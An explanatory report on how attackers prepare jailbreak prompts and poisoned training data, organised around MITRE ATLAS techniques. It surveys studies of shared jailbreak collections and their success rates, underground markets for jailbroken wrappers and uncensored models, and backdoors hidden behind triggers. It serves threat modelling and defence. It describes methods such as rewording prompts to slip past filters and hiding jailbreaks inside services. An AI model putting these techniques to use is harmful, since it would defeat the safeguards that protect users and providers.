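# How attackers prepare jailbreak prompts and poisoned datasets, and how defenders can plan for them

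## What attackers prepare before they touch a target

Resource development is the stage of an attack in which the adversary makes, buys or steals what it will later use. The idea comes from conventional computer security, where the resources include rented servers, false accounts and malicious software. People who attack artificial intelligence systems need those too, but they also use stored prompts that defeat a model's safeguards and training data that corrupts models trained on it. Much of this work happens long before the victim could notice anything, often on somebody else's computers.

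The usual reference for this stage is MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit, revises it regularly. A tactic is what the adversary is trying to achieve at a given point, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The July 2026 release lists sixteen tactics in order. The first, Reconnaissance, covers gathering information about the target, such as which models an organisation uses. The second, Resource Development, consists of "creating, purchasing, or compromising/stealing resources" that can support an attack. These include AI artifacts (models, datasets and the software around them), infrastructure, accounts and capabilities. Both tactics come before Initial Access, the adversary's first foothold in the system, and AI Model Access, some means of reaching the model itself.

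Suppose someone wants to abuse a shop's customer-service chatbot. They first find out which company's model the chatbot runs on, which is reconnaissance. They then collect prompts that defeat that model and open an account to test them on, which is resource development. Finally, they type one of the prompts into the shop's chat window, which is access and probably the only step that leaves a trace in the shop's own logs. Attackers do not follow this order strictly, because when a prompt fails in the chat window they go back to rewriting it.

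### The basic terms

A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. This gives it broad abilities but does not make it reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Those behaviours come from fine-tuning, a further round of training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. Companies that could never afford pretraining also use fine-tuning to adapt someone else's pretrained model to their own task.

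The difference matters to an attacker because pretraining and fine-tuning draw on different data. Much pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can write. Fine-tuning data may come from hired annotators, user feedback or datasets that developers download, and each source has its own weak points.

After training ends, the parameters stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. Users interact with the model by sending it text, called prompts. Some developers keep the parameters private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

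A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The safeguards may be refusals the model learned in fine-tuning, or separate filters that check inputs and outputs. The jailbreak doesn't change the model. Most jailbreaks work better for some requests than others, but a universal jailbreak works for many different forbidden requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker. A prompt library is a collection of jailbreak prompts kept for reuse. MITRE uses the word "jailbreak" more broadly, to include changing a model's parameters so that it stops refusing. A model altered in this way is usually called an uncensored model, and anyone with an open-weight model and some skill can make one.

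A poisoned dataset is training data that an attacker has altered or written so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker might add, remove or change examples, alter the labels that identify them, or manipulate user feedback. The effect can be broad, such as worse performance on all tasks, or limited to a single subject. It can also be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. The model otherwise behaves normally, so it can pass any test that doesn't include the trigger.

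Discussions of poisoning focus mostly on backdoors. An earlier entry in MITRE's catalogue, *Poison Training Data*, described the planted flaw as something a trigger activates later. In the July 2026 release, MITRE lists backdoors as one outcome alongside targeted errors, bias and unsafe behaviour. The broader wording is the better guide for defenders, because a search for triggers will not find poison that works without one.

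### How a prompt differs from poisoned data

The most recent official vocabulary comes from NIST, the US standards agency. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life cycle at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The document is a draft focused on AI agents, and its terms may still change because NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December 2026. The classification is already useful because jailbreak prompts and poisoned data differ greatly on nearly all of these criteria.

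A jailbreak works on a finished model, so the attacker can send it, read the answer and know within seconds whether it worked. If it didn't, changing a sentence and trying again takes almost no effort. Many products run on the same few models and, as MITRE points out, share their vulnerabilities. An attacker can therefore find a jailbreak through the model provider's own service and then use it against a different company's application, without that company seeing the earlier attempts. With an open-weight model, the attacker can test jailbreaks on a private copy, where no provider sees the attempts.

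A jailbreak prompt usually doesn't work for long. Once the provider finds it in its logs or on a public forum, it retrains the model or adjusts a filter to block the prompt. Sharing a prompt widely makes this more likely, so an attacker with a good one has a reason to keep it private. Open-weight models are again the exception, because the provider cannot patch a copy on someone else's machine.

Poisoning a dataset is a bet on a model that may not exist yet, and a lot has to go right:

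1. A developer has to collect the data.
2. The developer's filters have to leave it in.
3. The effect has to survive the rest of training, including fine-tuning that may push the other way.
4. The model has to go into use somewhere that matters to the attacker.
5. If the poison is a backdoor, somebody has to get the trigger in front of the model.

The attacker controls few of these steps and usually cannot observe them. A trial run on their own small model gives only an estimate. With pretraining data, the wait can last months, and the attacker may never see the model if the developer keeps it for internal use.

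In return, the attacker gets behaviour that, as MITRE notes, may persist in the trained model after the poisoned data is gone. Taking the dataset down protects people who would have downloaded it later, but not models that have already learned from it. There is also no obvious equivalent of patching, because a developer who suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger cannot write a filter for it.

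Jailbreaks and poisoned data also tend to have different victims. Someone using a jailbreak is often a user of the model trying to get something the provider wants to withhold. Poisoned data mostly harms other people, who use the model in good faith.

The contrast is strongest for closed models and pretraining data. It is weaker when a company fine-tunes on a downloaded dataset, since the company might deploy the resulting model within days. An attacker can also avoid most of the uncertainty by training the poisoned model themselves, checking that the hidden behaviour works, and uploading the model for others to use.

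### Where the preparation appears in ATLAS

Attackers often start by collecting what other people have put online. MITRE calls this acquiring public AI artifacts, a category that covers datasets, models and, since April 2026, the configuration files of AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which a model acts through tools, for example by sending email or running code. Its configuration files can reveal its tools, its instructions and sometimes its passwords. Attackers can also practice on a public model that resembles the victim's. Some of these artifacts sit on servers that the victim controls, so downloading them leaves a record, one of the few signs of preparation that a target could see.

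Attackers also prepare capabilities, which MITRE divides into those they obtain and those they develop. They can obtain attack code that researchers have published so that others can reproduce their results, ordinary software that they can repurpose, and generative models, including uncensored ones. They can also develop their own attacks, either from ideas in public papers or specifically for one target.

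AI service proxies, a newer entry from March 2026, are commercial services that resell access to AI models. They spread traffic over many accounts and several cloud platforms, so a provider looking at any one account sees only a fragment of a customer's activity and has trouble blocking it. Some of the accounts belong to legitimate customers, and criminals have taken them over to resell through the proxy. MITRE lists three uses for these proxies, which are copying a model by querying it on a large scale, generating malicious commands and writing phishing messages. A proxy would also suit someone who is testing jailbreaks and expects to lose accounts over it.

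Writing the prompts has its own entry, LLM (large language model) Prompt Crafting, which keeps its old number, AML.T0065, and its place under the Resource Development tactic. Adversaries use what they know about the target to write prompts that get past its defences, then revise them until they work consistently. MITRE lists using such a prompt as a separate technique, LLM Jailbreak, under the Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation tactics.

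The classification of poisoned data has changed more. In January 2024, *poison ai training data*, a catalogue entry by the security company Wiz, still listed the technique under both Resource Development and Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold. MITRE's July 2026 release lists Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) only under Persistence. The preparatory part is now in a new technique dated 31 July 2026, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115), which covers datasets, models and agent tools. It takes over from MITRE's older, narrower entry, *Publish Poisoned Datasets* (AML.T0019), which still appears under that number in earlier writing.

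The new classification separates steps that the older one combined. The attacker needs to carry out only the first step, publishing the artifact, which counts as resource development. Attackers typically publish on a hub, a public site where people share models, datasets or tools for AI agents. A victim then downloads the artifact and builds it into a system, which MITRE treats as a supply chain compromise and a form of initial access. If the artifact is a dataset, the victim then trains on it, and the effect persists.

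| Technique in the July 2026 release | Number | Tactic | Maturity grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire Public AI Artifacts | AML.T0002 | Resource Development | Realized |
| AI Service Proxies | AML.T0008.005 | Resource Development | Realized |
| Obtain Capabilities | AML.T0016 | Resource Development | Realized |
| Develop Capabilities | AML.T0017 | Resource Development | Realized |
| LLM Prompt Crafting | AML.T0065 | Resource Development | Realized |
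| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets | AML.T0115.000 | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models | AML.T0115.001 | Resource Development | Realized |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: AI Agent Tools | AML.T0115.002 | Resource Development | Realized |
| Training Data Poisoning | AML.T0020 | Persistence | Realized |
| Verify Attack | AML.T0042 | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |
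| LLM Jailbreak | AML.T0054 | Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation | Realized |

These entries will soon change. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has moved the catalogue to monthly releases, and that one project with industry partners helped to develop, update and expand it with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Releases after July may already have renumbered or regraded some of the entries in the table.

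### What the maturity grades mean

The last column of the table shows the level of evidence behind each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced it in September 2025. Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means that it has worked in a realistic demonstration or red-team exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Realized means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The grades help anyone drawing up a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, with what, by which route and to what effect.

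However, one incident is enough for a technique to get the top grade, "realized", so the grade doesn't measure how often the technique occurs, how reliably it works or how much harm it does.

A second difficulty is that one grade for a published artifact can cover different kinds of attack. MITRE rates poisoned datasets as demonstrated and poisoned models and agent tools as realized, but the entry on models covers both altered parameters and malicious code in the model file. In separate entries for these, MITRE rates malware embedded in a model file as realized and poisoned parameters as only demonstrated. Similarly, it rates hidden code inside an agent tool as realized, misleading instructions in a tool's description as demonstrated, and manipulated responses from a running tool as feasible. So the incidents behind the higher grades appear to largely involve ordinary malicious software distributed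 in AI models and tools, which is a real danger but a different one from models with hidden learned behaviour.

The table grades Training Data Poisoning as realized but not the publication of poisoned datasets, probably because the poisoning entry is broader. It also covers manipulated feedback and direct tampering with a victim's data, and an incident of either kind would justify the grade even if no one had published a poisoned dataset.

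### Kinds of evidence

Any such grade rests on different kinds of evidence, and one kind cannot replace another. In measurement studies, researchers collect, count and test material that people have already shared. This shows what circulates and how well it worked on the models of that date, but seldom who used it or for what purpose. Researchers who observe markets read criminal forums and shop listings to learn prices and what sellers think buyers want, but a seller's claim that a product works is only advertising until somebody tries it. Experiments are better at showing cause and effect, because researchers make the prompt or the poison themselves and can vary one thing at a time. The usual worry is whether a result from a small or older model carries over to a large commercial one. A feasibility study shows that an attack is possible, such as an outsider altering a source that developers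 train on, and perhaps what it would cost, even if nobody has ever carried it out. Case reports describe what attackers actually did. One good report is enough to establish that a kind of attack happens, but even a large number of them is a poor guide to how often, because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

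## Studies of shared jailbreak prompt collections

People began trading jailbreaks in public within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, mostly on Reddit and Discord. Much of the talk concerned DAN, a prompt that told the model to play a character with no rules. For *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023), researchers scraped about 66,000 posts from two Reddit forums in March 2023 and counted five terms connected with attacks. DAN dominated the discussion in both.

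### The first large collection

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents the first systematic collection of jailbreak prompts. It covers December 2022 to December 2023 and draws on 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The researchers relied mainly on users to identify the jailbreaks, since users usually tagged such posts or put them in a dedicated forum. They extracted the prompts automatically and checked the results by hand. This produced 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 (about 9%) were jailbreaks.

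Many of the 1,405 prompts were copies of each other with small changes. To group them, the researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into another, linked every pair that was similar enough, and ran an algorithm to find densely linked groups. It found 131 groups, which the paper calls "communities", although they are groups of similar texts, not people.

About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, each of these small families appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and circulated for 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on and revise the prompts that work, while the others disappear. This probably explains part of the difference, but in their tests the obscure prompts worked nearly as well as the famous ones.

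Most accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once (632 of 803). Only 28 accounts kept working on their prompts for more than 100 days, and they shared nine each on average. The most prolific account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to newer models as they came out.

Jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. A provider who watched the forums would therefore have about three weeks' warning before a wider audience found a prompt. From September 2023 onwards, however, the websites supplied more than 75% of new jailbreaks, and some jailbreak families started there.

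One family of prompts from Discord took much longer to spread, reaching the websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. In the Discord comments, the researchers found members explicitly asking each other not to repost the prompts in public, to avoid detection. The 23-day average covers only prompts that eventually got out, so it leaves out any group that kept its prompts secret.

### How long the prompts kept working

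Shen and colleagues also tested five prompts from each of the 11 large families. They combined each prompt with 390 questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy restricted at the time, ranging from malware to legal advice. They repeated each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question instead of refusing or evading it.

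Jailbreak prompts succeeded in 68.5% of attempts against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. That figure overstates their effect, because the model answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. It seldom refused to discuss subjects such as political lobbying, for example. The effect is clearer for questions the model normally refused. For those about illegal activity, the jailbreaks raised the success rate from 5.3% to 51.7%. For lobbying, they lowered it slightly, since some of the prompts gave the model a role unrelated to the question.

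The best prompts were much better than the average. Five of them succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. This proves only that anyone could have found it for that long. For evidence on how long prompts kept working, the researchers ran the same test on three successive versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Prompts from large families | Best prompt from a large family | Prompts from small families | Best prompt from a small family |
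|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

OpenAI's June update made almost no difference to the jailbreak prompts, but the November update stopped most of them from working. The November model also refused when the researchers put a harmless arithmetic problem inside one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised jailbreak prompts regardless of the request they contained.

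A safeguard of that sort is vulnerable to rewording. When the researchers used software to reword the broken prompts, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. It usually took fewer than ten tries to beat the original prompt's score. So after a patch, an old prompt library may still be useful to an attacker as raw material for new versions.

The last two columns of the table come from a random sample of 129 prompts from the small families. In November, these prompts remained slightly more effective than the famous ones, and three of them still worked more than 80% of the time. Three is a small number, but the result is consistent with the idea that providers block the prompts they see most often. By contrast, the original DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023. When the security company Palo Alto Networks later tested a range of AI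 products, the DAN approach succeeded less often than it once had, although every product was still vulnerable to some jailbreak.

### Ranking by vote

People looking for a working jailbreak prompt had to sort through many that didn't work. Stevens describes the early copied prompts as mostly noisy and unverified in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*. Shen and colleagues noticed that commenters often argued about whether shared prompts worked.

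JailbreakChat, a website active in 2023, collected jailbreak prompts and let users vote on them. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it operated. Users submitted prompts, which the site published after a brief check. Logged-in users then voted a prompt up if it worked for them and down if it didn't, and they could change their vote later. The site listed prompts by net votes, highest first. Most prompts had a marked gap where the user could put any request, so a newcomer only had to copy and paste.

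Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site from February to December 2023 and tracked the votes for 76 reusable prompts. The most popular prompts changed repeatedly. Vote totals lag behind these changes because a prompt that has stopped working keeps its old votes until people withdraw them, so a more experienced user would look for prompts that were gaining votes quickly. To train and test detectors, the researchers used both total votes and recent gains to simulate which jailbreaks people would have used each day, but nobody observed what the site's visitors actually chose.

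The votes were also a weak test. Users voted on whether a prompt had satisfied them, without trying a common set of questions, so a prompt that was good at producing rude jokes could rank above one that was good at producing malware.

Piet and colleagues found a similar problem in the data that Shen and colleagues had released. They started with 3,219 entries labeled as jailbreaks, more than the 1,405 in the original paper, and removing duplicates left 2,674. Only about 900 of these were universal jailbreaks. More than a thousand others were long role-playing stories from a single website, written to get sexually explicit text out of models with weak safeguards. Others were harmful questions with no jailbreak attached, harmless prompts, or instructions to the reader. Even the deduplicated count was about three times too high as an estimate of how many reusable prompts attackers can find in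 public.

### Newer prompts against newer models

By 2025, both the models and the methods of collecting prompts had changed. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) built an automated system that made hourly checks of Reddit, Discord, X, specialised security forums and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The system searched posts for 127 terms related to attacks, and a language model then judged whether the matching posts contained anything relevant to security. Between January and May 2025 this produced 352 candidates, of which 312 were readable. Merging prompts that were close in meaning left 198.

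They then rewrote each prompt in 71 ways, for example by translating it, adding harmless text or encoding it with a cipher, and sent the results to nine commercial OpenAI and Anthropic models, all since superseded.

| Where the system found the prompt | Prompts | Share of the 198 | Success on all nine models | Success on Anthropic's models | Success on OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 42.9% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
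| Reddit | 62 | 31.3% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| GitHub | 36 | 18.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Security forums | 15 | 7.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Gasmi and colleagues describe Discord as the source of 42.9% of first-seen jailbreaks and as the place where people develop them before they spread elsewhere. The second claim goes further than their data, because they took a snapshot and did not follow individual prompts between platforms. "First seen" therefore means first seen by their system. But Open Measures, a company that monitors online platforms, also found that people now discover jailbreaks on 4chan, work on them together on Discord and sell on Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*.

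The 2.8% success rate for Discord prompts is an average over all tests, not the share of prompts that worked. Each prompt went through 71 rewrites and nine models, which makes 639 tests. A prompt that defeats all nine models in one version and fails in the other 70 scores 9 out of 639, or 1.4%, about the same as the GitHub average. That prompt would still be very useful to an attacker, who could keep the version that worked and discard the rest. But an average of 1.4% could equally come from a collection in which one prompt in 70 always works and the other 69 never do. The averages alone don't show which is closer to the truth.

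An unskilled attacker who picks a public prompt at random, alters it in some standard way and tries it on whichever model is at hand will nearly always fail. Even the best of the 71 rewriting methods, an emotional appeal, succeeded only 4.9% of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet, and few of the methods did well on both companies' models. Fixed rewrites seem to have become less effective since then. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), they succeeded in only 0.04% and 0.17% of roughly 50,000 attempts on each model, while attacks that adapted to the model's answers did better.

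The exact PrompTrend figures warrant caution. The researchers classed 44.9% of all responses as neutral, a category that includes partial compliance, so some useful answers may not have counted as successes. They also report success rates of 11.3% for prompts they scored as low risk and 16.9% for those they scored as moderate risk, which cannot be averages over the same tests as the overall rate of 2%. These higher rates come from 22,152 tests, exactly 312 prompts times 71 rewrites, so perhaps a rewritten prompt counted as a success if it worked on any of the nine models. If so, the higher rates are closer to what an attacker with access to several models would see. The differences between platforms are small by the researchers' own measure, so the ranking of Discord above Reddit and GitHub also deserves little weight.

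The gap between 68.5% in 2023 and about 2% in 2025 does not measure how much safer models became. Shen and colleagues mostly tested prompts from popular families, exactly as people had posted them, and included many questions that the models would have answered anyway. Their comparison of three versions of GPT-3.5 is much better evidence of improvement, because only the model changed.

### Who uses jailbreaks, and why

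By mid-2024, about a quarter of regular chatbot users in the UK had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused, as Grosse and Ebert found in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). They screened 3,270 adults, a sample designed to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed full answers from 906 people who used a chatbot at least once a week.

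The researchers asked people whether a chatbot had ever refused them a task, and then whether they had tried to get the answer anyway. They didn't ask about jailbreaking by name because many people do it without knowing the word. Of the 906 people, 114 had tried once and 117 several times, together about two-thirds of those who remembered a refusal, so trying again seems to be the normal reaction. Extended to the whole population, these figures would mean that roughly one UK adult in eleven had attempted something like a jailbreak.

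Their reasons were mostly ordinary: 129 wanted to explore what the chatbot could do, 121 did it for entertainment and 120 wanted a specific piece of information (they could give more than one reason). One person was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood the request.

The survey is good evidence that most people who try to get past a refusal are not attackers, with two reservations. It offered three reasons for trying, none of them malicious, and someone who wanted instructions for fraud could truthfully choose "looking for specific information". It also asked about trying to get past a refusal, not about sharing prompts, and it counted rephrasing a question after a refusal as trying. For people who post prompts, the best evidence is still that nearly four in five accounts in the 2023 collection posted only once, which looks more like curiosity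 than a criminal business.

Most users aren't very skilled. In the user study for *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 39 of 46 novices and 11 of 46 experts began by typing in the forbidden question, which never worked. The experts were more likely to skip this step because they already knew that ChatGPT would refuse.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analysed the complexity of 2.2 million real chats from public datasets, using measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and predictability. The language in jailbreak attempts was hardly more complex than in other conversations, even in data from a hacking conference. However, the study identified jailbreaks with software that scores text for toxicity, so it could count a user who swore at the chatbot as attempting a jailbreak and might miss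 a polite, successful request for dangerous instructions. The result probably describes hostile conversations in general better than it describes skilled attacks.

*Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) reports that users of Google's and OpenAI's chatbots turned photographs of clothed women into revealing images, often without the women's consent. Users exchanged prompts for this in a Reddit thread that has since been deleted. A threat model for an image generator would have to include people like these, who may have thought of themselves as hobbyists and had no interest in breaking into anything.

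The number of attempted jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of how many attackers a chatbot company has. If a quarter of regular users try a jailbreak at some point, most of the attempts in the company's logs will come from curious customers, and a serious attacker who first tested a prompt elsewhere may make only one.

### What public channels leave out

All the collections favour prompts whose owners did not mind if they were found and blocked. Gasmi and colleagues monitored only public channels in English. Shen and colleagues included Discord servers that people join by invitation, but they found them through a public directory and considered only the 20 with the most members, so their sample could not include a small group that never advertised itself. The collected prompts are also the ones a provider could most easily have found and blocked, so tests on them probably underestimate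 what a well-prepared attacker has available.

How many jailbreak prompts are kept private is still a guess. Gasmi and colleagues gave each prompt a risk score out of 100, and none scored above 47. They took this as a sign that the most serious jailbreaks stay private. This is weak evidence, because the score depends partly on how much attention a prompt had received online, so even a dangerous prompt would score lower if it was new or little known.

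More direct evidence that strong private collections exist comes from defenders, not attackers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking safeguards in actual use. Some of the testers had submitted their work to Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, and others worked for the UK and US governments' AI safety institutes. A search of Reddit and Discord would probably miss most of this material. Criminals could keep similar collections that outsiders would be unable to count.

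Public collections are also becoming harder to make. On 18 December 2025, Reddit closed its main forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks, which had grown from about 13,500 members in 2023 to more than 229,000 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). It was one of three Reddit forums that Shen and colleagues had used. Many of its members moved to Discord. X had already announced terms that forbid jailbreaking from January 2026.

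## Reports from criminal forums and markets

Security companies employ analysts to read criminal forums, follow sellers on the messaging service Telegram and sometimes buy their products. Their reports cover people who want to use jailbreaks in crimes or sell them, a group that the public prompt collections mostly miss.

### What forum members discuss

BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI on criminal forums, according to CNews' *Теневой ИИ* ("Shadow AI"). It found that 77% were about bypassing restrictions on public models and 22% were about uncensored models. Only about 1% were about using AI at particular stages of an attack, such as choosing targets or writing phishing messages.

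BI.ZONE gave no exact dates for its sample, but it saw a surge of discussion in December 2025 and January 2026. It attributed the surge to major model releases, from Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 in November to GPT-5.2 in December. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* describes similar talk about alleged jailbreaks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models released on 9 June 2026. Providers should therefore expect people to start trading supposed jailbreaks as soon as a new model appears, whether or not the first ones work.

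Bitsight tracked thousands of posts on 16 forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* reports that jailbreaking was still the biggest topic and that talk about it grew by about three quarters. Discussion of AI in general grew by 45%, while mentions of ransomware fell by 49% and mentions of phishing by 8.5%, so the growth in jailbreak talk was not simply a result of busier forums. Bitsight thinks that takedowns and moves to closed channels explain part of the fall in ransomware talk. The same could happen to jailbreak talk, and a drop in mentions would then mean that the trade had become harder to monitor.

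Advertisements show a different pattern from conversations. Red Security, another Russian company, analysed more than 700,000 advertisements from October 2025 to October 2026, according to CNews' *Red Security* (2026). The number offering a ready-made AI service tripled over the year, and these now make up 34% of posts about AI-assisted attacks and fraud. About 40% of the services were models without restrictions, another 40% were tools for particular jobs such as phishing or card fraud, and 12% automated much of an attack. Separate prompts, deepfakes and guides still outnumbered these services. This is broadly consistent with BI.ZONE's figures, since people can talk mostly about free jailbreaks and still pay for something that saves them the trouble.

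Open Measures describes jailbreaks moving from 4chan through Discord to sale on Telegram. Its researcher Ryan Aliapoulios told IT Brew that people also use X to promote them, often in posts that link to Discord, but said this was more his own interpretation than a result from data. If the platforms do have these separate roles, someone who watches only Telegram will see a jailbreak after most of its development is over.

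### The market in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao et al., 2024) was the first systematic study of the trade. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still one of the few studies in which outsiders bought and analyzed the products. It draws on 13,353 listings collected from nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 of them advertised AI services for crime, and these covered 14 services. The first appeared in April 2023, and the number of listings rose from two to 12 during July and August.

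The researchers obtained nine of the services, paying for seven and getting two as free samples. They read the source code where they had it and otherwise watched the network traffic. None of the models they could identify had been developed by the sellers. Most were older OpenAI models or an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2. Relying on other developers' models made the services fragile. By March 2024, five of the nine had stopped working, three of them because OpenAI had retired the models they used.

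WormGPT, the best-known brand, took in $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023, according to the public transaction records of two cryptocurrency addresses. Of this, $26,783 came from 27 Bitcoin payments averaging almost $1,000 each, and the other $1,542 came from 57 payments in a second currency. Lin and colleagues call this revenue staggering, but most of it came from a few large buyers rather than a mass market. WormGPT was also one of three services that the researchers paid for but never got access to, so some of the revenue may have come from buyers who received nothing.

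Free alternatives were more popular. Lin and colleagues found 198 chatbots set up for malicious purposes on two ordinary hosting platforms, where anyone could try them. On the platform that published usage figures, the malicious chatbots averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots. The number of criminals among the users is unknown, and many users were probably only curious.

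### What sellers offer now

Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market in prompt packs (bundles of jailbreak prompts), wrappers, Telegram bots, open-weight models, and stolen accounts and keys. Prompt packs compete with free material. Stevens found a forum post still offering a free ChatGPT jailbreak from 2023.

A wrapper is a program that passes a customer's requests to an existing model and adds a jailbreak to each one. The customer types an ordinary question and never sees the jailbreak. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined "uncensored" products on a criminal forum and found that they ran on models from xAI and Mistral, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Cybercriminals weaponize jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*.

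Some criminal services now include a jailbreak as a hidden component. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a phishing platform that uses several AI models to read stolen email and draft fraudulent messages. The operators wrote the jailbreak once, and every customer benefits from it without needing to know anything about AI. The platform stayed online after researchers exposed it, and its operators added more AI features. Defenders could disrupt the service for all its customers by blocking that single prompt, at least until the operators replace it.

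A tool's brand name is a poor guide to the software behind it. The creator of the original WormGPT closed it in August 2023, and Rapid7 found that the modern versions share no code with it. A price or user count for "WormGPT" may therefore refer to any of several unrelated products. One of them, WormGPT 4, cost $50 a month in late 2025, according to Palo Alto Networks research reported by the Russian magazine Хакер (2025). *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов*, in the newspaper Ведомости, gives other recent prices, and CNews' *Positive Technologies и ИТМО* (2026) gives a price range from a study by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University.

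| What the sellers offered | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 AI services for crime | $5 as a single payment, up to $199 a month | 2023 | Lin and colleagues |
| WormGPT 4 | $50 a month, or $220 for lifetime access | Late 2025 | Хакер |
| Models from at least three sellers tracked by the security company Group-IB | $30 to $200 a month | January 2026 | Ведомости |
| Uncensored models tracked by BI.ZONE | Free, or $6 to $990 a month | 2026 | CNews |
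| Ordinary models sold as unrestricted "hacking AI" | $60 to $700 | 2026 | CNews |

Oleg Skulkin, who heads BI.ZONE's threat-intelligence team, told Vedomosti that a standard subscription costs $20 to $50 a month and a premium one $200 to $350, close to the price of a legitimate chatbot. The most expensive offers reach $1,000 a month or $3,000 a year, so a year costs the same as three months. Sellers probably offer this discount because they don't expect customers to stay. Skulkin says the buyers are mainly beginners, who pay so they don't have to defeat a model's safeguards or run a model on their own equipment.

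### Uncensored models instead of jailbreaks

Someone who can run an open-weight model has less need for any of these services. On a rented server, no model provider checks the requests, keeps logs or bans accounts. The user can make an uncensored version or download somebody else's, if they trust that nothing is hidden in it. BI.ZONE estimates that about 70% of the uncensored products on the forums are altered open-weight models and the other 30% are wrappers, meaning public models with a built-in jailbreak.

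In Bitsight's sample, mentions of the Chinese open-weight models GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums now rank models by how readily they comply, and some remove the safety training themselves. Bitsight takes this as a sign that skilled criminals are moving to open-weight models.

Academic researchers saw a similar shift begin earlier. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied 97,895 AI-related forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and read about 3,200 of them closely. They later extended the data to July 2026. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks for the main commercial chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Members turned to sharing jailbreaks for open-weight models, which they could run on their own machines, where no provider could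 patch them.

The models that offer this permanence are weaker. Hughes and colleagues describe the offline models that forum members used as much less useful, slower and demanding on hardware. Positive Technologies estimates that open-weight models match closed ones on hacking and other security tasks after 5 to 13 months, so an attacker who switches gives up perhaps a year of progress. That loss matters a lot to an attacker looking for new software flaws but hardly at all to one writing a phishing email.

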